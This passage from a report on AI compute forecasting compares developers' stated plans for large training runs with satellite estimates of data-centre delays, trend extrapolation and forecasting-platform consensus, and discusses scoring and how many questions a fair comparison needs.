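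The clearest conflict so far between satellite images and stated dates concerns data centres due in 2026. SynMax's images suggested that about 40% of them, including projects for Microsoft and OpenAI, might be late, some by more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies denied it. Nobody can settle the dispute until the opening dates have passed, and SynMax sells the data behind its estimate. Images also miss important details, such as whether the chips inside are connected. Still, an official who had both a developer's private completion date and a satellite estimate would know which plans to ask about again.

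### Beating the trend and the crowd

A corrected survey is useful only if it predicts better than methods that need no answers from developers. The simplest such method is to extend the trend. Starting from Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, fivefold annual growth would have taken the largest run past 10^27 FLOP around December 2025 and would take it to about 10^28 by June 2027. This extrapolation may be badly wrong, because Epoch AI's overview still lists Grok 4 as the largest run, though the overview may be outdated.

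*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that extending trends has worked reasonably well in technology but can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus. Developers should have an advantage at those moments, because they know when they have changed their plans for a large training run. A fair comparison of developers' stated plans with trend extrapolation therefore has to include some breakthroughs or plateaus.

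Extending a trend is generally hard to beat. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a tournament with 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that, on the 38 of 172 questions scored so far, individual forecasters did no better than assuming no change or extending the trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts and showed some sign of beating the no-change rule, but not the trend. The questions favoured simple rules, since many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. On AI, the forecasters were far too cautious. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to the mathematics olympiad result that AI systems achieved in July 2025.

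*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the same tournament included a question on how much money would be spent on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. A survey of developers could include the 2030 question word for word.

Public forecasting platforms are the other competing source of forecasts. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) fits the topic almost exactly. It covers a training run of at least 10^27 FLOP for a model published before 1 June 2027. In December 2025 the platform's consensus probability was 81% for an American developer and 55% for a foreign one, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*.

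The quadratic rule above can compare such a forecast with a survey's. Suppose a corrected survey had given a 35% forecast, as in the invented example. If an American developer publishes such a model in time, the platform's 81% scores 0.96 and the survey's 35% scores 0.58. If none does, they score 0.34 and 0.88 respectively.

Checking whether a forecast came true can be hard. The RAND question relies on developers' own statements where they exist and otherwise on Epoch AI's estimates, however uncertain. Estimates in Epoch AI's lowest confidence grade could be off by a factor of about 31 in either direction, so a run of well under 10^27 could count as a yes. A developer that answers the survey could also determine how the question resolves by what it chooses to announce.

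Other platforms have had worse trouble. In October 2025, Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, a small play-money market, put the chance of a public 10^27 FLOP model by the end of that year at 57%. In February 2026, after the deadline, Manifold still listed it at 28%. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) gave a 90% chance of a finding that some model had passed 10^26 FLOP. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked the order that had required developers to report such runs. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) stopped taking forecasts in March 2025, although it is not due to resolve until the end of 2030.

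Forecasting platforms may not be hard to beat on AI questions. An older assessment hosted by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that Metaculus did only slightly better than chance on them. Extrapolating the trend is probably a harder baseline for a survey of developers to beat.

Officials could run the comparison in private. On the day of each survey, they would record the corrected survey forecast, the trend forecast and the platforms' consensus for the same questions, using the same deadlines and the same rule for deciding the outcome. The regulator could determine outcomes more reliably from its own compute figures than from outside estimates, and it could publish the scores without revealing any company's plans.

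The main obstacle is the number of questions. If the survey beats the trend by 0.04 points on average, and the gap varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2, it would take about 100 independent questions to be reasonably sure that the advantage was real. Asking five developers about several sizes every quarter would produce 100 questions within two years, but a single chip delay could determine the answers to dozens of them, so the effective number of independent questions would be much smaller.
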